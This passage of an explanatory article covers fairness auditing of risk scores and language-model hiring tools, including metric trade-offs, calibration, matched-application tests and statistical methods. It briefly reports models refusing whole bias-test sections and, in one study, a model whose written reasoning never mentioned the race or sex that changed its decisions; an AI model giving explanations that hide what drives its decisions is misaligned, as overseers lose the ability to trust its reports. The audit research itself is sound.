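The lender could equalise the false positive rates by lowering group A's rate to 17%, but if the PPV stayed at 0.6, the tool would miss 74% of that group's defaulters instead of 40%. The lender could instead make the tool worse for group B, by flagging people at random until both error rates were 40% in both groups. The tool would then reject another 160 good borrowers in group B without approving any more people in group A, and a flag would be right 60% of the time in group A but only 39% of the time in group B. Chouldechova suggests that the best course may sometimes be to let predictive values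 differ by setting a separate cut-off for each group.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They set three conditions: strict calibration within each group, the same average score for defaulters in both groups, and the same average score for good borrowers in both groups. A scoring method can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or if prediction is perfect.

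The reason takes only a few lines of algebra. Let *x* be the average score of defaulters and *y* the average score of good borrowers. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which rearranges to:

$$y = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-x)$$

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, both groups can satisfy the equation only when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0. Every defaulter then scores 1 and every good borrower scores 0, so the tool predicts perfectly.

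Nobody can predict default or rearrest perfectly, and two groups rarely have identical base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a method can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The conflict matters less when the difference in base rates is small. With base rates of 30% and 32%, the tool above would have false positive rates of 17% and 19%, a gap few auditors would worry about. The theorem applies equally to loan officers and judges who estimate risk without software. Much of the dispute over COMPAS was a conflict of this kind, with critics comparing error rates and the vendor comparing predictive values.

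### The case against comparing error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that unequal error rates are poor evidence of unfairness. They would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and usually apply the same cut-off to everyone. The cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a default costs a lender four times what a repaid loan earns, for example, the lender should approve anyone whose risk of default is below 20%.

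Error rates under a single cut-off depend on how risk is distributed within each group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues illustrate this with diabetes screening. In their data, diabetes affects about 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans. If doctors screen everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, they will screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. The false positive rates, meaning the shares of people without diabetes who are screened, are 79% and 67%.

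To screen 75% of each group, doctors would have to raise the cut-off to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans at relatively high risk would miss a useful test, and some white Americans would have an unnecessary one. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that, for almost every possible set of risk distributions, the policy with the best results for individuals has unequal selection rates and unequal false positive rates.

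A false positive rate can also fall when nobody's treatment improves. Suppose an advertising campaign attracts another 500 applicants from group A who are certain to repay, and the tool flags none of them. The group's false positive rate drops from 40% to 20%, but the lender still rejects the same 200 good borrowers.

Hardt and colleagues defend equal error rates because they give decision-makers a reason to collect better data. If a tool predicts badly for one group, the requirement shifts the burden of its mistakes to the decision-maker. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that a gap in error rates need not come from bad data. In records from Broward County, Florida, their predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white defendants, but the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. They could equalise the rates by discarding information about Black defendants until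 the predictions for that group were barely better than chance.

A more persuasive defence is that error rates show who is harmed by the mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that people who will not default or reoffend receive higher scores in one group than in the other, though they have done nothing to warrant them. Chouldechova shows that if every flag carries the same penalty, the average penalty for these people differs between the groups by that amount multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a wrongful rejection costs a borrower $1,000, good borrowers lose an average of $400 each in group A and about $171 in group B. They lose this money even if the tool estimates risk as well as anyone could.

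The argument for a single cut-off also depends on accurate risk estimates, and an audit is often meant to check whether they are accurate. If a model overstates one group's risk, that group faces a stricter standard under a single cut-off. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) reconstructed a fintech lender's risk model, which did not use race or sex. The reconstructed model tended to understate the risk of default for Black borrowers and slightly overstated it for women.

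An auditor should treat a gap in error rates as a reason to investigate. If the scores are calibrated for each group, especially near the cut-off, and the model uses the relevant information available, different base rates probably explain the gap. Otherwise, the model may be the cause.

Some researchers doubt that base rates differ as much as the records suggest. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues there is no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others. If so, higher rearrest rates among Black defendants partly reflect how the justice system operates, and the conflict between the definitions is smaller than it appears.

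### When the recorded outcome is biased

Error rates, predictive value and calibration depend on a record of what people did, and that record may be wrong. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Many people recorded as not reoffending may therefore have reoffended without being caught.

This can make a fair tool look biased. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people reoffend in each of two groups, and a tool flags 300 of the 400 reoffenders and 100 of the other 600 people. It treats both groups identically, with a true false positive rate of 17%. But police catch 75% of reoffenders in the first group, which they patrol heavily, and 50% in the second:

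| | Heavily policed group | Lightly policed group |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded base rate | 30% | 20% |
| Recorded false positive rate | 25% | 31% |
| Recorded predictive value | 56% | 38% |

The tool would appear biased against the lightly policed group in the audit. If the developer responded by flagging fewer people in that group, the tool would become biased against the heavily policed one. Calibration has the same weakness, because a score that matches arrest rates perfectly will still exaggerate the relative risk of people the police watch more closely.

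Some outcomes are more reliable than others. Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer arrests for violent crime to arrests for drug offences, because the racial breakdown of violent arrests resembles what victims report. They also consider default a good measure, since failure to pay is what a lender wants to predict. Kusner and colleagues point out that a borrower may default because a prejudiced employer refused them a job. The record is accurate, but a lender who relies on it passes on the employer's discrimination.

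Often there is no record of the outcome. A lender doesn't learn whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so the 320 false positives in the lending example would be invisible in real data. An employer doesn't see how rejected candidates would have performed either. The lender could approve a small random sample of flagged applicants to see whether they repay, much as Bana suggested for employers, but it would have to accept some extra defaults.

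### Scores from language models

A conventional credit model learns from past loans, so its developers can fit its scores to observed default rates. A deployer can ask a language model for a risk score without giving it any loan records, so a stated risk of 20% could correspond to almost any real default rate.

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, asked 17 models whether people described in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. To measure calibration, they sorted people into ten bands by score and compared the average score in each band with the share who earned that much. The average gap, weighted by the number of people in each band, is called the expected calibration error. It was close to zero for a conventional model trained on the data. GPT-4o mini's error was 0.24 when the researchers took the score from the model's probabilities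 for two multiple-choice answers, but 0.05 when they asked it to state a number. A deployer could therefore make the scores much better or worse calibrated by changing the prompt.

Some of the models were also miscalibrated by race. The two worst gave Black people scores that were on average 0.13 and 0.17 lower than those of Asian people with the same real chance of a high income.

A model can rank people well even if its probabilities are wrong. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 31 datasets and found that the models often picked out the higher-risk people but gave scores that were consistently too high or too low. Such errors would matter little to a lender that approved the 100 safest applicants, but a lender that approved everyone whose predicted risk was below 20% could approve far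 too many people or far too few.

These models are old, but results for newer ones are mixed. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimated success rates on three cybersecurity benchmarks with calibration errors of only 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega et al., 2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical problems that it predicted it could probably resolve. Its average predicted chance of success was 62%, but it resolved only 10% of them.

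Neither study involved predictions about people, but the contrast suggests that good calibration on one task doesn't guarantee good calibration on another. An auditor should check calibration using the deployer's model, prompt and applicants, and repeat the check if any of them changes.

### How an auditor chooses

The choice of measure depends partly on what happens to the people a tool flags. If they are refused a loan or given a longer sentence, those flagged wrongly suffer most, and the auditor should look closely at false positives. False negatives matter more when a flag leads to extra support, because the people the tool misses go without it. Chouldechova mentions a US federal tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, that is meant to guide efforts to reduce reoffending. A high score on it may bring a benefit, unlike a high score at sentencing.

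The auditor should also ask the deployer how much harm each kind of error does, because the answer implies a cut-off. Suppose a lender reports that it loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. Those figures justify lending up to a 20% risk of default, so rejecting everyone above 10% is too strict by the lender's own figures. The figures may also leave out what borrowers lose from these errors.

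The quality of the outcome data also limits which definition an auditor can use. Employers seldom have a reliable measure of how every applicant would have performed, so auditors of hiring tools usually have to rely on selection rates within each job, supported by matched-application tests. Lenders have repayment records for the people they approved, so auditors can check calibration by group. For sentencing tools, error rates and calibration are more informative when the outcome is violent rearrest than when it is any rearrest, which includes minor drug offences.

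The auditor should make these choices before seeing any results. The tool in the lending example passes on predictive value and false negatives and fails on selection rates and false positives, so a vendor that looked at the results first could truthfully advertise two passes. A written plan should specify the measure, the groups, the outcome, the cut-off and the largest acceptable gap. It should also state whether the gap is a difference or a ratio. False positive rates of 2% and 1% are one percentage point apart, but one is double the other. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* reports both figures for this reason.

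*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) tested a credit model against limits set in its own evaluation protocol. The model's group disparity of 0.064 was within the limit of 0.10, but its calibration error of 0.117 exceeded the limit of 0.05. An audit of group disparity alone would have missed the calibration failure, which matters because the model's probabilities determine whether a loan officer sees an applicant as high, moderate or low risk.

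## How are language models tested with matched applications?

In a matched-application test, the auditor doesn't need to know how well rejected applicants would have done the job, because a fair tool should give both applications in a pair the same answer, whatever the right answer is.

Auditors can run these tests on language models at a large scale. Gao and colleagues collected about 670,000 decisions from their fourteen models for the race tests alone, roughly eight times the number of applications that Kline and colleagues sent to real employers. But even a large test can mislead if the auditor chooses the wrong prompt, names or statistics.

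### Fixing the configuration

The auditor first records the exact model version, prompt, settings, output format and threshold that the deployer uses, and keeps them unchanged until the test ends. If the vendor updates the model during the test, the auditor has tested two models and may not be able to separate their results.

Gao and colleagues prompted each model to act as an HR hiring manager deciding whether to offer a candidate a phone interview. They turned off the hidden reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 models can do before answering, so employers who leave it on may get different results.

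Vohra and Ravikiran warn that a model's answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, and two of the services they used added randomness that they couldn't control. An auditor should therefore send some applications twice with nothing changed. If 3% of them get a different answer the second time, random variation could also explain different answers in about 3% of matched pairs.

The threshold for approval can also affect the result. In the test by Gao and colleagues, the share of "yes" answers ranged from 13% for one model to 91% for another. A model that approves 91% of applicants will usually approve both members of a pair, so its result may not hold for an employer that interviews one applicant in twenty.

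Auditors have no settled standard for testing language models with matched applications. The US standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

### Choosing the applications

The applications should resemble the ones the tool will receive, and some should be close to the threshold, where a small bias can change the decision. Gao and colleagues made their 24,024 pairs by inventing four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs. The two candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex. The models read each profile as structured data, whereas a deployed product may have to read a formatted CV.

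In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) instead used real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They obtained the applications through a public records request and kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded interview. Details in a real application can contradict the identity an auditor gives it, so they removed references to husbands, wives and parenthood. They also replaced each applicant's college, which might have been a women's college or a historically Black one, with one of three comparable Texas universities chosen at random.

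A language model can also write the applications. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) describe a two-stage method in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. A model first writes neutral résumés with no name, age or nationality. It then adds a particular identity to each résumé, under instructions to leave the skills and experience unchanged. Six neutral résumés and nine identities produce 60 applications, so the test is small enough for an employer to repeat whenever the vendor retrains the tool.

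Some of the neutral résumés are deliberately unsuitable for the job. A tool that inflated every score for one group would never wrongly reject a qualified member of that group, but it would let through unqualified ones. An auditor who tested only qualified candidates would not notice this error.

When the model adds identity details to a résumé, it may also make the résumé better or worse. To check for this, Yashwant and colleagues compare how closely the two versions match the job description, using the same similarity score that ranks the candidates. This check is weak because a biased ranking model would also give the two versions different scores, and the auditor could mistake that bias for a change in quality. It would be safer to delete the identity details from both versions and compare the remaining text line by line. Yashwant and colleagues also recommend using different model families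 to write and score the applications, since models tend to score their own writing higher.

### Signalling identity

Audits usually signal an applicant's group through a name, which only works if the model associates the name with that group. Gao and colleagues used lists of distinctively Black and white names that researchers had used in field experiments. Gaebler and colleagues started with 100,000 names from North Carolina's voter file, trained a statistical model to predict race and sex from a name, and kept the 20 most strongly predictive names for each combination of race and sex. They then asked the language models to state each applicant's race and sex. In most cases more than 90% of the answers matched the intended identity, and most of the exceptions were refusals or unusable answers from weaker models.

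This check exposed a problem in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), which signalled race through names, affiliations and languages. Four models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants almost perfectly but identified the white applicants as white only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. Comparing Black and white applicants in that study is therefore closer to comparing Black applicants with people of unstated race.

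The relevant signals also depend on the country. In India, for example, an auditor might test names associated with caste. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes the Indian evidence as thin and mixed. In one study, models shortlisted candidates with dominant-caste names more often, but in another, swapping names in interview transcripts had no significant effect.

Different signals of the same identity can lead to different conclusions. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. They signalled that the user was Black or white through a first name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label, and measured how each signal shifted the answers. The correlation between these shifts was about 0.99 for different lists of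 names, 0.84 for names and explicit labels, and only 0.49 for dialect and the other signals.

The type of signal mattered more than the race it conveyed. The shifts for Black and white users had a correlation of 0.98 when race was signaled the same way, compared with 0.66 for users of the same race when it was signaled differently. Dialect and explicit labels often produced a racial gap, but names usually produced little or none. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, the direction of the gap also depended on the signal.

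An auditor who finds no gap when varying names should therefore test at least one other signal that real applications contain. Many CVs include memberships and pronouns, and an interview transcript could reveal dialect, but few applicants state their race outright, as in "I am a Black man".

### Changing one thing at a time

Keita and colleagues show why an auditor should avoid changing several things at once. They made male and female versions of 2,484 anonymous résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary for each. The male versions had "Mr.", "he/him" and adjectives such as "decisive", while the female versions had "Mrs." or "Ms.", "she/her" and adjectives such as "empathetic". Every model estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1% to 3% on average.

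The men's and women's applications differed slightly in their descriptive wording, so the gap does not show that the models pay women less for the same application. In a follow-up with 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues separated the effect of adjectives and similar phrases from that of the name, title and pronouns. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptive wording accounted for the rest. A penalty for "empathetic" could still disadvantage women if more women than men describe themselves that way, but an employer would need a fix other than hiding names.

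The example test by Yashwant and colleagues has the same weakness, because each of its nine identities differs from the neutral one in at least two ways. One is an older woman with a long commute who speaks both English and French. If the tool ranks her lower, the auditor can't tell whether her sex, her age or the commute is responsible.

### Assigning names at random

An auditor who tests separate pairs can draw the names at random, as Gao and colleagues did. Random assignment is harder when a tool ranks several candidates together, because identical résumés look artificial side by side. *FAIRE* (2025) repeatedly asked models to rank groups of five résumés, one for each race and all adapted from different originals, then compared the average rank of each race. This design works only if each race receives equally good résumés on average. The auditor should also shuffle the order, since models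 can favour candidates by their position in the list.

Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a mistake of this kind. When they reran part of their hiring test with reworded instructions, applicants with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. But the Black names in that part of the data were on weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for the others. When they compared ratings of the same applications, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01 points.

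### Testing the gap

Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo on 24,024 pairs of candidates, and it gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 of them. In 953 pairs, the answer was yes only for the candidate with the white-sounding name, and in 443 it was yes only for the candidate with the Black-sounding name. Dividing the difference of 510 pairs by 24,024 gives the gap of 2.12 percentage points.

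Only the 1,396 pairs with different answers carry information about the gap. If the model favoured neither group, these pairs should split roughly evenly, with about 698 each way. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split departs from that. With *b* pairs favouring one group and *c* the other:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(|953-443|-1)^2}{953+443} = \frac{509^2}{1396} \approx 185.6$$

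A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The two-sample z-test for selection rates would also detect this gap, but less decisively, with a z of about 8 instead of 13.6. That test does not account for the pairing, so differences between strong and weak candidates add noise.

GPT-5.4-mini favoured the white-sounding name in 871 pairs and the Black-sounding name in 904. The test gives (33 − 1)²/1,775, or about 0.58, and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven more than 40% of the time. But GPT-5.4-mini gave the two names different answers in 7.4% of pairs, compared with 5.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Individual candidates were therefore no less likely to get a different answer under the other name with the newer model, even though it showed no clear preference for either group overall.

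The "− 1" in the formula is a continuity correction. It makes little difference to a test this large, but Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against it because it misses real differences in small samples. In one of their medical examples, 16 pairs differed in one direction and 6 in the other. The p-value, the probability that chance would produce a split at least that uneven, was 0.033 without the correction and 0.055 with it. With the same split and the usual 0.05 cutoff, an auditor using the correction would report no significant difference. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test instead, which is easy to calculate and rarely gives too many false alarms.

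### What Gao and colleagues found

None of the thirteen models released from 2024 onward significantly favoured white-sounding names. Nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and the other four, including GPT-5.4-mini, showed no measurable gap. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

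Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train bias out of their models first reversed its direction and then, at OpenAI, largely removed it. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and they can't show that older models in general favoured white applicants because GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model they tested from before 2024. The researchers also point out that a preference for Black applicants is no more acceptable in a screening tool than a preference for white applicants.

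### How many pairs to test

The number of pairs an auditor needs depends on the smallest gap worth detecting, *g*, and on the share of pairs that get different answers, *d*. The manual for Stata's *power pairedproportions*, a command in a statistics package, gives a formula that works out as follows for a significance level of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting the gap:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d-g^2}}{g}\right)^2$$

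Suppose 5% of pairs get different answers and the auditor wants to detect a gap of one percentage point. With *d* = 0.05 and *g* = 0.01, the formula gives about 3,900 pairs. About 196 of those would get different answers, with roughly 118 favouring one group and 78 the other. Other assumptions change the number considerably:

| Pairs with different answers | Gap to detect | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
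| 5% | 2 points | about 980 |
| 5% | 1 point | about 3,900 |
| 5% | 0.5 points | about 15,700 |
| 15% | 1 point | about 11,800 |

Detecting a gap half as large requires four times as many pairs. Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson (2016) point out in *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies* that the share of pairs that get different answers is hard to predict. It ranged from 2% to 15% across the models that Gao and colleagues tested, so an auditor should estimate it from a small pilot.

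A small test can make a biased tool look fair. For GPT-5.4-mini, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.48 points in favour of Black-sounding names to 0.21 points in favour of white-sounding ones, which rules out a gap of one point. With 500 pairs, the interval would have extended about 2.4 points either side of the estimate. The auditor could still have reported "no significant gap", but could not have ruled out a gap of two points.

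It is better to set a limit on the acceptable gap in advance and then check whether the whole interval falls within it. Vohra and Ravikiran used a limit of 0.090 rating points, the size of an effect in an earlier study. Their interval extended to an advantage of 0.084 points for Black names, just within the limit.

### Avoiding false alarms

An auditor who runs enough comparisons will find a gap somewhere. Keita and colleagues used five models, two HR roles, six ethnic groups and three kinds of output, which allow hundreds of comparisons. The auditor should therefore name one primary test before collecting any data. Vohra and Ravikiran's primary test was whether the hiring gap between Black and white applicants reversed when models ranked candidates instead of rating them. They treated everything else as secondary and reported later additions separately.

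Even a planned set of tests needs a correction for the number of tests. If none of fourteen models is biased and their results are independent, there is a 51% chance that at least one will show a significant gap at the 5% level. Gao and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests, so each model's gap had to be significant at about the 0.36% level. Two findings in favour of Black-sounding names, for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, were no longer significant, which left seven significant findings. Vohra and Ravikiran used the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg correction for their 36 planned comparisons, and none remained significant.

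### Allowing for repeated files and names

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but in Gao and colleagues' test, four pairs shared each job posting. If a model is close to its threshold for one posting, all four pairs may be unusually sensitive to the name. The researchers therefore drew 6,006 postings at random from their sample, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gap. They did this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results for GPT-3.5-turbo ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points.

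Their conclusions barely changed, but clustering matters more when an auditor has only a few base files. Vohra and Ravikiran put 40 names on each of 12 profiles, which gave 480 applications per domain but only 12 different candidates. They used a mixed-effects model, which lets each profile and name have its own typical score. NIST found that such models often measure the uncertainty in AI tests more precisely than current techniques do.

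Names cause the same problem. If a model scores one of a group's five names unusually low, the whole group can look disadvantaged. Gao and colleagues resampled postings but not names, which recur throughout their data. A simple check, which Vohra and Ravikiran used, is to leave out one name at a time and see whether the result changes.

### The test on real teaching applications

Gaebler and colleagues first compared outcomes across racial groups. They had GPT-3.5 rate each real applicant from 1 to 5 using the job description, résumé and interview transcript. Among those who scored 5, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants. With a cut-off of 4, white applicants did better, and with a cut-off of 3, the groups were nearly equal. The figures were imprecise, and an outcome audit cannot show whether bias caused the gaps.

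They then made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two sexes, and gave them to eight models. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white applicants. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, a later version of the study with 11 models found modest gaps in the same direction.

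The researchers also varied the task, though only for GPT-3.5. The pattern persisted when they reworded the prompt, left out the interview, told the model to follow EEOC guidelines, or moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia.

GPT-3.5 favoured minority applicants when it rated full teaching applications, but GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white-sounding names when it gave yes-or-no answers on short profiles. The bias may depend as much on the task as on the model's age, which complicates Gao and colleagues' account of a reversal between generations.

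### What matched applications miss

A name also signals social class. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their test can't separate the effect of class from the effect of race. If a model scores Jamal lower because it associates the name with poverty, Black applicants still suffer, but the auditor can't attribute the whole gap to race. Using names with different class associations within each race would help show how much class matters.

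Matched applications also can't reveal disparities that come from real differences in people's histories, for the same reason they would miss the effect of Schuster's physical test. A tool that rejected everyone with a career break would show no gap between matched men and women, even if it turned away many more women than men in practice.

Removing names doesn't solve this problem either. When Gaebler and colleagues deleted names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the real teaching applications, the differences between groups barely changed, and the models could still infer applicants' race and sex accurately. A matched test that swapped only names would show no bias in a tool that removes names first, because the swap wouldn't change the text the model receives.

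## Why do audits of language models disagree?

Audits of language models have reached opposite conclusions about whom the models favour. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models on nine occupations and found that the models favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of tests. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (An, Huang and colleagues, VoxDev, 2025) summarises a study in which five models scored about 361,000 invented résumés. All five scored women above men, and most scored Black men below white men. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, always in favour of Black and female candidates. In November 2026, Keita and colleagues reported that five models, most of them older, all estimated higher salaries for men.

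Some of this conflict arises only because the studies report different quantities. The 85.1% is a share of 27 significance tests, one for each combination of model and occupation, and doesn't measure the size of the gaps. An and colleagues report in VoxDev that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black men 0.30 points below equally qualified white men on a 100-point scale. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants, even this small penalty would lower a Black man's chances of advancing by 1.4 percentage points. That is not far below the 2.1-point gap that Kline and colleagues found among real employers.

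The audits still find bias in conflicting directions. Comparing their headline results can't show why, because the studies differ in models, résumés, prompts and outputs at once. Experiments that change one of these at a time are more informative.

### The age of the model

Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white-sounding names while most newer models favoured Black-sounding ones, so an audit from 2023 may not apply to a product on sale in 2026. Audits of the same model also disagree, so the model's age can't be the whole explanation. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men in the test by Gao and colleagues, but women in the study that An and colleagues describe in VoxDev.

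Newer models don't look less biased on every test either. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compared ten recent models with six older or smaller ones, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, on six tests of gender bias. The older and smaller models showed more bias on only two of them.

### Ratings, choices, salaries and descriptions

Models can show a clear preference when they choose between two people and almost none when they rate the same people separately. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names and asked again. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model favoured women. When asked to score each CV alone from 1 to 10, the models rated women negligibly higher,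 and no single model showed a significant gap.

A likely reason is that the CVs were closely matched. Two similar CVs may both score 8 when a model rates them separately, so a slight preference doesn't show in the scores. If the model has to pick one, that preference can decide the outcome. A model could therefore pass an audit of its scores and still favour one sex when an employer uses it to choose between finalists.

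*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) found that having models rank requests instead of rating them could reverse the direction of a gap. Lukk wrote 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, with names that signalled the claimant's race and sex. When 14 models rated each request from 1 to 5, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 more and Asian claimants 0.05 more. When the models ranked several requests together, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions below white claimants. Hispanic claimants also ranked slightly lower, though chance could explain that gap, and Black claimants showed no clear difference. All these effects are small, but two auditors, one using only ratings and the other only rankings, would have reported opposite gaps between Asian and white claimants.

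In the study by Keita and colleagues, the models estimated higher salaries for the male versions of a résumé, and the first job they suggested was managerial 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points more often for men. The models used warmer adjectives for the female versions when they wrote a recommendation, but most of that difference came from wording the researchers had put in the résumés. Keita and colleagues point out that their salary result need not conflict with the interview result from Karvonen and Marks, because estimating pay and deciding whom to interview are different tasks. A model could invite more women to interviews and still suggest paying them less.

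Guey and colleagues found a similar split when they ran ten tests of occupational gender bias on the same ten models. In one test, each model had to hire either a man or an equally qualified woman. Six of the nine models that answered clearly favoured women, and the other three were close to even. But when the models described imaginary workers or worked out whom a pronoun referred to, they usually followed the stereotype for the occupation. When the hiring test varied social class instead of gender, the models picked the working-class candidate over one from an elite background in 273 of 278 decisions.

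The tests also differed in which models they ranked as most biased. Guey and colleagues measured the agreement between eight of the tests with Kendall's W, which equals 1 if every test ranks the models in the same order. The result was 0.07, below the average of 0.12 expected from random rankings. With so few models, the researchers could rule out strong agreement but not weak agreement. Each test also had only 12 to 40 questions, so some of the disagreement is noise. The researchers estimate that ranking such similar models reliably would take about 38 questions instead of 12 for the hiring test, and about 1,000 instead of 32 for their own test, BiasLab. An employer who picks a model because it came top in one bias benchmark has little reason to expect it to come top in another.

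Refusals also make comparisons harder. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every question in the hiring test for gender, so it had no score and the researchers left it out of the rankings. It and GPT-5.2 declined to choose between candidates by age, though both would choose by social class. Dropping refusals may remove the most cautious model from the comparison, but counting them as unbiased would reward a model for not answering. Guey and colleagues suggest reporting the refusal rate next to the bias score.

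### How the application signals identity

Tonneau and colleagues showed that auditing the same model with names, dialect or explicit labels can lead to different conclusions. Lists of names can also differ in more than race. To reflect the US population, Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black men's names. A model may therefore favour the white names partly because they are more common, and Rozado notes that the study found an effect of name frequency. An auditor could separate the two effects by adding white names that are as rare as the Black ones.

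Karvonen and Marks tested whether models respond to a signal of race that remains when an employer removes names. They added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés, and the models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Colleges also differ in prestige, so race may not be the only reason. Using a separate set of scenarios, they had found a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished Black from white applicants. When they neutralised this pattern, the preference shrank, which suggests that race was at least partly responsible.

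Adding a second signal of gender can strengthen an effect. When Rozado added an explicit "Gender" field to CVs that already had names, the share of choices that went to women rose from 56.9% to 58.9%. The models also chose candidates who listed pronouns over those who didn't 53% of the time, and this helped both men and women. An auditor who added pronouns to only one group's CVs could mistake this preference for a gender gap.

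### Realistic prompts

Many tests use a short prompt that doesn't mention an employer. Karvonen and Marks found almost no bias when they added instructions not to discriminate to prompts of this kind. They then kept those instructions and added a real company's name and location, and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. Gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash when they answered yes or no.

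These details combined in unpredictable ways. Asking the commercial models to reason before they answered removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Meta's description contained language about diversity, which might have explained the preference for Black and female candidates. When the researchers deleted that language, the gaps stayed about the same size.

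The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's race or sex, and its reasoning never mentioned race or sex. An auditor therefore can't clear a tool by reading its explanations and has to compare its decisions across race and sex.

Realistic details don't always bring out bias. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) reports very small gaps by race and sex in three current models, even with weaker candidates, casual prompts and "culture-fit" language meant to provoke bias. One model did react to a few explicit signals of minority status. Newer models may be less sensitive to context, but the two studies also used different résumés and prompts.

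An audit's result may depend as much on how clear-cut its cases are as on the prompt. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on emergency scenarios that varied people's apparent religion, sex and race. Bias appeared when the incident's severity was ambiguous and largely disappeared when the call made the priority clear. If the same is true of hiring, an audit that uses only very strong and very weak candidates will find less bias than one that uses borderline candidates.

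### Real applicants and a vendor's comparison

An outcome audit and a matched test can give opposite results for the same model. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) had nine language models score about 10,000 real applications from 2023 and 2024, with names removed, and used each model's median score as the cut-off. GPT-4o selected 65.9% of Black applicants, 68.5% of white applicants and 76.6% of Asian applicants, but in the matched test by Karvonen and Marks it favoured Black candidates over white ones. Both results can be right because real applicants differ in qualifications and in the jobs they apply for, while matched applicants don't.

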